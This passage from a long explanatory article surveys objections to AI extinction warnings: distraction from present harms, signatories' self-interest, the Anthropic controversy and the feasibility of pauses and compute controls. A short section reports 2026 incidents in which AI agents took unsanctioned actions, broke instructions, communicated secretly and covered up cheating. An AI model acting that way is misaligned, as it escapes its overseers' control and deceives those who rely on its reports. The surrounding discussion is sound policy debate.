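In 2015, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better analogy was planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe, drink or eat.

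Ng responded to the extinction statement by saying that he worried more about another pandemic, climate change and an asteroid. He expected AI to help with all three, so he wanted it to advance faster. That is a good reason to count the lives that might be lost if AI is delayed. But AI might still add a danger of its own, and it might be worth getting the same medicines later.

Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, adds that people have raised false alarms before. She told NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that Altman had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but that many stronger models have followed and it now seems quaint. In 2019, however, OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam. The episode is a reason to doubt the company's judgement of what is dangerous, but it is weak evidence about extinction risk.

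### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions in the real world, which gave both sides new evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents had alarmed many researchers inside the laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described such behavior as partly what people who fear AI had long predicted, because a program can choose dangerous or illegal ways to reach a goal a person gave it. David Krueger, who signed the extinction statement, told the newspaper that people were handing AI more and more power as it automated the economy.

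Sceptics blame the people in charge of the agents. A Los Angeles Times columnist argued later that month that the agents were still under human control and that their handlers had encouraged the behavior and then stopped paying attention. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own will. It accepts that they broke instructions, communicated secretly and covered up cheating, and says software can do terrible damage without being self-aware.

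The argument about loss of control requires only that a system pursue an objective in ways its makers did not intend and could not prevent in time, whether or not it has a will of its own. The incidents are direct evidence of that on a small scale, and blaming them on careless supervision is not reassuring if companies remain careless with stronger systems. They are not evidence for the later steps towards extinction, because the companies could still shut the agents down. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says we are "very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that an escaped virus worries him more.

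### The authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The charge of distraction came within days of the pause letter. The letter's first note cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The paper criticized large language models for repeating social biases and using a great deal of energy, and called them parrots because they string words together by probability without understanding them. Bender objected that the paper was about existing language models and their harms, and did not discuss any such intelligence.

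All four published a joint response on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they said their paper had also proposed. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and turned the discussion towards imagined digital minds. They criticised longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, for ignoring the harms AI was already causing: exploited workers and "massive data theft", synthetic media that spreads prejudice and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

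They also objected to language that treats AI systems as if they had minds. If people think that a machine acts by itself, they may trust it too much and forget that its makers are responsible. The four wanted regulation with several specific requirements:

- Companies must make clear when people are seeing synthetic media.
- They must document and disclose their training data and model designs.
- They must answer for what their products produce.

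They also wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work had been taken by companies, and workers who filter disturbing material from models.

The letter asked about propaganda and jobs and called for audits and liability, so the four went too far in complaining that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. Most of the early signatories the MIT students interviewed feared roughly the harms the four listed. The real conflict between the two texts is over what makes AI dangerous. The Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories to stop training more powerful systems, whereas the four considered the companies' conduct more important than the power of their models.

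Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the pause letter, later made a similar complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real risks worse.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety responded to this objection when the extinction statement appeared, writing that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. The center also called it "crucial" in its press release to address the harm people were already experiencing. This shows that the center did not want to distract from present harms, but its warning could still have that effect.

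### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such warnings distract individuals from AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

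| Headlines that participants read | What they described |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | AI as a catastrophe for humanity |
| Immediate harm | Present problems such as discrimination and misinformation |
| Benefits | What AI could do for people |

Participants then answered questions about both kinds of risk. Headlines warning of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. A drop in that concern would have been evidence that the warnings distracted them. People remained much more concerned about present harms, which included biased decisions and lost jobs, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

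The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small distraction effect. If each experiment had 3,600 participants in three equal groups, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 0.08 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point. The experiments may have divided participants differently, but a large effect would still have been hard to miss.

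The experiments also do not measure the effect of months of coverage, because people read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards. The questions may also hide a distraction effect. People might forget about biased hiring software when the news is full of stories about AI killing people, but a survey that asks about bias reminds them of it. And people can say they are very concerned about both problems without giving both the same time or money.

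Narayanan welcomed the paper and wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguished distracting individuals, which the experiments tested, from distracting the campaigners who influence policy. He did not think the campaigners had been distracted either, because those working on AI ethics and AI safety had benefited from each other's work even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

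### Public attention and funding

A late 2023 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for this distraction effect outside a survey, by comparing attention to present harms before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to those worried about extinction.

Google searches for most of the topics and critics in the sample had risen. The author then estimated how searches for each of 14 topics changed with searches about existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of them showed no distinguishable effect. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for Bender rose by 0.4, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

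These estimates are weak, as their author admitted, because other events, such as new products and lawsuits, also affected what people searched for. Several critics' Twitter followings also grew at least as fast as before, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained followers suddenly around that time. Journalists who cover a warning often look for someone who disagrees, so the statements may have given their critics publicity.

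The author also compiled a list of grants made by two foundations that support work on present harms. The Distributed AI Research Institute in the table is Gebru's organization.

| Funder and recipient | Earlier grant | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over three years (2021) | $1.10 million over two years |
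| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years (2021) | $0.35 million over two years |

The annual value of all three grants grew, the first from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. This is good evidence that funding did not collapse. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, and funding for all kinds of AI work was increasing. The organizations might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

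### Legislators' time

Legislators have less room to add a new concern than survey participants do. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and if it spends an hour on superintelligence, it cannot also use that time to discuss biased hiring software. Four researchers made this argument in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, noting that institutions have limited attention and that people copy one another in deciding what deserves it. But the hour might equally have come from a subject unrelated to AI, or the warning might have persuaded the committee to hold more hearings on AI overall.

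The forum analysis includes some evidence on whether governments were distracted from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. But at the British government's AI summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organizers had said beforehand that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

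This evidence doesn't measure how much time legislators spent on each kind of risk. A bill may take a member's staff an afternoon or a year, and most never become law. The executive order addressed both kinds of risk in one document, but it doesn't show what the order would have contained without the warnings. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that disputes over bias turned American conservatives against anything called AI "safety". To test either complaint, researchers would need to compare how committees and their staff divided their time before and after the spring of 2023, and estimate how they would have divided it otherwise.

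## The objection that the signatories serve their own interests

Other critics are more concerned with who profits from the warnings than with what the warnings distract from. They accuse executives of advertising their own products and of seeking rules that smaller companies could not afford to follow. They also suspect that some signatories of the pause letter wanted time to catch up with OpenAI, and that the organizers' donors have investments in the industry. These accusations rest on different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

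### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product might end human life also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The Pixel Envy blog post *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* called the extinction statement self-serving and hard to take as seriously as its wording suggests. The post questioned Sam Altman's motives because he had objected to regulations that he and his peers had no part in writing, but admitted that this might be too cynical. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* pointed out that OpenAI released a ChatGPT iPhone app two days after Altman asked Congress to regulate AI.

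David Sacks, a venture capitalist who later fell out publicly with Anthropic while serving as President Trump's AI adviser, made this charge against Dario Amodei in May 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that admires Sacks, he accepted that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but thought Amodei habitually turned such worries into the most sensational headline possible and suspected an "agenda". A columnist wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) that AI companies sell services for finding the security flaws that their own models have made easier to exploit.

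The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) explains why telling investors they might die could still attract them. If the fears are exaggerated, shareholders keep their profits, and if the fears are right, nobody will be alive to regret the purchase. A warning about lawsuits would worry investors more, because they would survive to lose the money. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent above their offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026.

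This shows that warnings of extinction need not hurt a company, but not that they help it. Nobody seems to have measured whether they bring in customers or capital. They also have drawbacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic had told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies often list hypothetical risks in such filings, but Anthropic was already fighting the White House in court over limits on how the military could use its models.

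Amodei told CBS News that people can already check some of his claims, while others depend on what happens in the future (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that he and OpenAI's leaders were still asking for stricter rules on 30 November. Anthropic had sold its shares by then, so the warnings were not simply meant to promote the sale.

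### Rules that smaller companies cannot afford

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to control. The investor Marc Andreessen accused AI chief executives of seeking it in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published a week after the extinction statement. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was harmful and bootleggers supported because a ban let them sell it illegally. Andreessen cast the executives as the bootleggers, who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and free models.

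In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which Hassabis denied. That month Andrew Ng said some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Two years later, Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) examines the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said in Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* that public fear gives the company leverage over the rules. Anthropic's spokeswoman replied that its precautions were necessary, and Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

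The economic argument is sound. If complying with a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. Delay has a similar effect, because a large company can earn money from its existing products while it waits, and a new company may not have any. In August 2026 Sacks called a proposal for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues.

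But legislators can exempt small companies. In Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman proposed licences for powerful AI models but said the rules should not burden start-ups or open-source developers working below a certain level of capability. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The companies' lobbying does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a category with strict obligations. OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes Anthropic's record as mixed. The company asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said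 its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally supporting it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes companies disclose their safety practices.

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. These totals do not show which rules the companies wanted, but on individual bills OpenAI and Google mostly tried to weaken regulation, as other large companies do. That makes it less likely that their leaders signed the extinction statement to get strict rules, but it also raises doubts about how much they wanted governments to act on it.

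A company can still try to capture regulation by writing it. In October 2026 a federal AI bill drafted by Anthropic leaked, and Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see its published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company would like to become law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. He supports regulating AI and objected that Anthropic seemed willing to accept too little.

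### Elon Musk and xAI

A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI more than anyone trying to catch up, as Elon Musk was. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. On 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter, he registered a company called X.AI in Nevada. In April, New York Times reporters pointed out the contrast between his warnings and his new AI project, and he announced xAI publicly in July.

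Musk's motive is better documented than most signatories'. The pause would hardly have affected his company in its first months, since he needed that time to hire researchers and buy chips. xAI's first model, released in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI could have built it without breaking the pause.

Other evidence suggests that Musk was also worried about AI. In 2014, before he helped to found any AI company, he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI. He later said he had known the letter would be futile but had wanted to be on record as recommending a pause. His conduct is consistent with both believing that AI is dangerous and wanting to beat OpenAI.

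The accusation applies to few signatories besides him. Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, also competed with OpenAI. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who helped with the letter's text, had no company that a pause would have helped catch up.

### The organizers' money

Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Congress, and that critics worried about its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was also a major donor to the Center for AI Safety. Public records and press reports document the largest early gifts to both organizers.

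| Organizer | Donor | Gift | Donor's stake in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Elon Musk | $10 million, announced in 2015 | Co-founded OpenAI later that year and xAI in 2023 |
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin | Cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million, 2021 | No leading AI company; he co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | About $10.6 million, 2022–2023 | Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic |
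| Center for AI Safety | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | $6.5 million, 2022 | Owned a large share of Anthropic until its bankruptcy |

Musk's gift drew press coverage in 2023, but Buterin's was more than sixty times as large. The institute is also linked to the industry through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led the first large investment in Anthropic.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. In July 2024, the website Pirate Wires pointed out that he had done so while an affiliate of his centre was sponsoring SB 1047. The bill would have required safety checks, which could have brought Gray Swan business. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

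Some accusations go further than the evidence. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion article, presents Anthropic's backers, safety groups and a journalism charity that Moskovitz helps to fund as parts of one campaign. It also says that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. But hiring a publicist doesn't make a warning insincere, and Coxon's warning accused Anthropic itself.

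In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety led a public campaign against Anthropic, even though two of the center's largest early donors had owned part of the company. This is evidence that donors don't control what the organizers say. Donors may still influence which groups exist, since someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy is unlikely to fund an organization that warns about it.

### Warnings from people with little to sell

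Many signatories are academics who do not sell AI, including professors who study pandemics or nuclear technology. An alarming statement can still bring them attention and research grants. But they could also have got these by arguing, as several of the statements' critics did, that the alarm was false.

Some executives warned about AI before they had AI companies to protect. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called for regulation soon afterwards. He co-founded OpenAI that December. Shane Legg, who also signed the extinction statement, discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei worked on AI accidents at Google in 2016, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports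 that Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. This is good evidence that the executives did not invent the worry to sell a product, although they may now have commercial reasons to repeat it.

After years of listening to companies, Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears extinction, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned but thought this made matters worse. Shapira argued that Anthropic makes it acceptable for everyone to build AI by treating safety as a problem that a careful company can solve.

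The critics have interests as well. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and would have suffered from limits on open-source AI. Managers at Booz Allen Hamilton and Credo AI told InformationWeek that people should carry on with AI and develop safety measures alongside it, and their companies were working together on products for responsible AI. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, most of the arguments on both sides would fail.

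A warning can be true even if the people who sign it stand to gain from it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, for example, and fire is a real danger. But self-interest does make testimony weaker evidence, which matters here because a signature is only testimony.

### How much an interested signature counts

Suppose a reader thinks an executive is as likely to be sincerely worried as not. To use invented numbers, a worried executive would sign a statement 60 percent of the time, and an unworried one would sign 30 percent of the time for the publicity. Because a worried executive is twice as likely to sign, a signature raises the odds of sincere worry from even to 2 to 1.

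A retired professor with little to gain might still have a 60 percent chance of signing if worried, but only a 5 percent chance if not. A signature would then be twelve times as likely if the worry is real, which would raise the odds of real worry from even to 12 to 1.

| Signatory | Signs if worried | Signs if not worried | Odds of sincere worry after signing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
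| Much to gain | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Little to gain | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The wording of a statement affects these numbers. If an executive signed a demand to stop their own company's most profitable work, that would be much better evidence of worry than signing the extinction statement.

All this concerns what signatories believe, and they may be wrong. How strongly their belief indicates danger depends on how well experts can recognize it. Suppose that 60 percent of experts would be worried if AI threatened extinction and 40 percent would be worried if it did not. Proof that one expert was sincerely worried would then multiply the odds of a real danger by only 1.5. A signature is weaker evidence than proof, so it would multiply the odds by about 1.4 if it came from the professor and 1.14 if it came from the executive.

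On these numbers, a signature loses most of its value as evidence if the signatory has a stake in the matter, though even a disinterested signature is weak evidence. Ten executives with the same motive also provide weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses. Someone who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction learns more from the arguments and experiments than from any list of signatories.

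### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published an open letter accusing the company of self-interest. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to gain power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement three and a half years earlier.

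The Center for AI Safety said in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. But its later newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, says that the centre led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website are the centre's. The National initially counted at least 80 signatories, and the newsletter reports more than 1,000.

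The centre's evidence is strongest on self-improving AI. Mint reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that the company's leaders warn the public that the same process could cause extinction. The two claims are compatible, since a process can be both profitable and dangerous, but they show Anthropic profiting from what it calls a danger, as the statement alleges.

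The charge about weakened pledges refers mainly to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it lacked certain safeguards. The charge about lobbying is less clear. According to Exame, the centre says Anthropic resisted SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and a bill called the AEGIS Act, and privately wanted federal rules to override state ones. The centre says Anthropic supported SB 53 because the company backs rules it already meets. This explanation is plausible, but critics could use it to dismiss any law the company supports.

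The signatories disagree about how fast AI should advance and whether it is dangerous. Nate Soares expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence gives a machine that power. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Émile Torres is a prominent critic of that movement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

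The signatories could agree on this text because it attributes the claim about losing control to Anthropic. They have to believe that the company says one thing and does another, but not that AI could escape anyone's control. The statement is therefore almost no evidence of concern about extinction, even though the organizer was the same as in 2023.

In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) questioned the signatories' own motives. Verdon's main worry was that Anthropic would use regulation to bind its competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI but left in 2025, and the title borrows an insult that Musk likes to use against Anthropic. Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety since 2023 for a one-dollar salary and no shares. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a partisan opinion piece, argues that the centre and the Future of Life Institute also want power,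 because their proposals would give governments control over chips and research.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but did not sign because he found the text too strong. Self-interest can also keep people from signing. Hendrycks said that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the text but feared for their relationships or future funding. His centre's newsletter calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work, which is hard to reconcile with the gifts from Buterin and Moskovitz. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so a group hoping for some of that money has a reason to keep quiet.

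Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National and does not seem to have answered the statement since, but it had defended itself on similar points before. After Coxon's resignation in September, it told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. It had justified the change in February by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. On the day of the share sale, Amodei said that avoiding the risks "depends on the choices made by the people building AI", which is close to the signatories' complaint.

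## The objection that the demands were too weak or unworkable

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. This is a version of many critics' older objection to the pause letter, that nobody could make a pause work. Others, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought a six-month pause would achieve too little even if every laboratory stopped.

### Yudkowsky's refusal to sign

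Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about superhuman AI for about twenty years. In his essay for Time, he called a six-month moratorium better than none and said he respected everyone who had signed the letter, but he thought it understated the danger. He was less worried about AI that could compete with people than about AI smarter than people, which he thought a laboratory might create without noticing.

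Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. They would also have only one chance to get it right. He proposed much stronger measures:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI
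- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would fall as algorithms became more efficient
- tracking of every GPU sold
- willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war

Some readers accused him of calling for violence, or for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, he replied that every law ultimately rests on force and that honest supporters of a treaty should say so. He said he had meant a conventional strike on a data centre, which countries should be prepared to carry out even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that attacking a country that had not signed the treaty would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

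The plan follows from his near certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Deciding whether to bomb a rogue data centre would be much harder for someone who thought it had a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and that bombing it had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war.

Supporters of the letter mostly defended it as a first step. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, signed it for that reason but preferred Yudkowsky's position, according to Zvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Zvi thought a short pause would hardly slow AI down but would show that laboratories could cooperate. He wrote that six weeks would be too short to achieve anything and that nobody would agree to six years.

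Max Tegmark made a similar concession in September 2023, telling Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. He later dropped the fixed length for the pause. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, he wanted companies to stop making models more powerful until they could meet agreed safety standards. That position is much closer to Yudkowsky's, although it did not include air strikes.

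### Rivals at home and abroad

Fortune (2023) reported that Bill Gates asked who could stop and whether every country would agree to do so. Two days later, it quoted former Google head Eric Schmidt as saying that a pause "will simply benefit China". The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) also said that a pause would not work. In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole pointed out that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them.

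The Future of Life Institute replied that nobody "wins" by developing AI that they may be unable to control, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The first answer will not persuade a government that expects to control its AI, and the second depends on how far ahead the leading country is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The second answer may have been right in March 2023, but it would be a poor defence of the same pause today.

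Tegmark told Albergotti that technology lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control, so it has its own reason to prevent a company from building a superintelligence that could overthrow it. He wanted each government to restrain its own companies first and then negotiate with the others. The party's wish to stay in control is a good reason to expect Beijing to supervise Chinese companies, but it does not rule out a secret government project like the Soviet one. An agreement would therefore need inspections, which take far longer than six months to arrange.

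The more immediate problem for a six-month pause was competition among a few American companies. Zvi thought at most four organizations could have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 in that time. Andrew Ng objected that they would never all agree to pause without government pressure, which he also opposed.

### A faster jump afterwards

Some critics feared that a pause could make AI more dangerous. If governments banned the training of more powerful models for five years, chip makers would keep improving their products, and companies could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended. AI might then improve as much in months as it otherwise would have in years, leaving researchers little time to find and correct problems. Researchers call the computing power left unused during a pause a hardware overhang.

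Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, estimated in *AI pause will likely backfire* how much computing power per dollar would grow during a pause. It had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. She thought lifting the pause gradually would help, but doubted that governments would manage this carefully.

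The Future of Life Institute did not address this objection in its published answers. Zvi considered it a serious problem for a long pause but not for a short one. Belrose's own figures support him, since chips would improve by only about 15 percent in six months.

Algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The calculation below combines the two rates to find how much further the same training budget would go after a pause.

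| Length of pause | Gain from cheaper chips | Gain from better algorithms | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Two years | 1.7 times | 9 times | 16 times |
| Five years | 4 times | 243 times | About 970 times |

The five-year figure is probably too high, because researchers test some of their ideas in large training runs, which the pause would stop. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used tens of times more computation for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, so a twofold gain after six months is small by comparison. The table also suggests that a long pause on training would need to address algorithms even more urgently than chips.

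There is little historical evidence either way. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no example of a technology that jumped ahead in this way after a pause. A reader commenting on a copy of the article suggested warships as a possible example, since the great powers limited their construction by treaty between the world wars. Total tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the others.

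### The line at GPT-4

The institute proposed total training computation as the measure, but OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's figure from its technical report, so its competitors could not have known the exact limit. The laboratories could have agreed on a round number instead, and that would probably have worked for six months.

A fixed limit on training computation would become less useful over several years. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* warned that developers might find ways to build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a company could match GPT-4 after two years with a ninth of the computation. Yudkowsky had proposed lowering the ceiling over time to account for this, but the institute had not.

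### Government control

Brookings doubted that the American government could impose the moratorium that the letter requested as a fallback. No federal or state body had clear authority to impose one, and companies would go to court at once, perhaps arguing that the First Amendment gives them a right to train models on data they have lawfully collected. Officials lacked the staff and equipment to check compliance and would have to rely on companies' own declarations. Violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower because computing power, unlike uranium, is easy to obtain and has countless legitimate uses.

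That last claim is too pessimistic about the largest training runs. Tegmark pointed out that few companies make the necessary chips, and that the facilities use megawatts of power and are visible from space. Brookings' concern is more serious for smaller facilities, which will matter more as algorithms improve.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued that temporary government programmes often become permanent. This happened in Germany, where the government shut the country's oldest nuclear reactors in March 2011 for a planned three months, and they never restarted. Zvi answered that the pause was not a government programme, because a few laboratories were meant to agree to it among themselves. That was the first option in the letter, but the letter also called for governments to step in if it failed, so it was fair for Cowen to criticise that request too. The institute's published answers do not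 discuss the danger of excessive government power.

Belrose objected more broadly that countries were unlikely to agree to a worldwide moratorium, and that if they did, the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

Dean Ball raised the same worry in his objection to the Superintelligence Statement in 2025. In slides published by the World Bank, Arvind Narayanan made a similar criticism of defences against superintelligence, though not of this statement in particular. He argued that many of them require companies and governments to concentrate power, which makes society less resilient. He also thought that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading would make the shocks more sudden when it eventually spread.

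The Future of Life Institute did not say in the statement how anyone would enforce a prohibition. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, describe one way to do it in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their agreement would work as follows:

1. The United States and China form a coalition and govern it through an executive council. Other countries join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.
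2. Members locate existing AI chips through sales records, power use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. They track new chips from the factory.
3. Anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, has to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.
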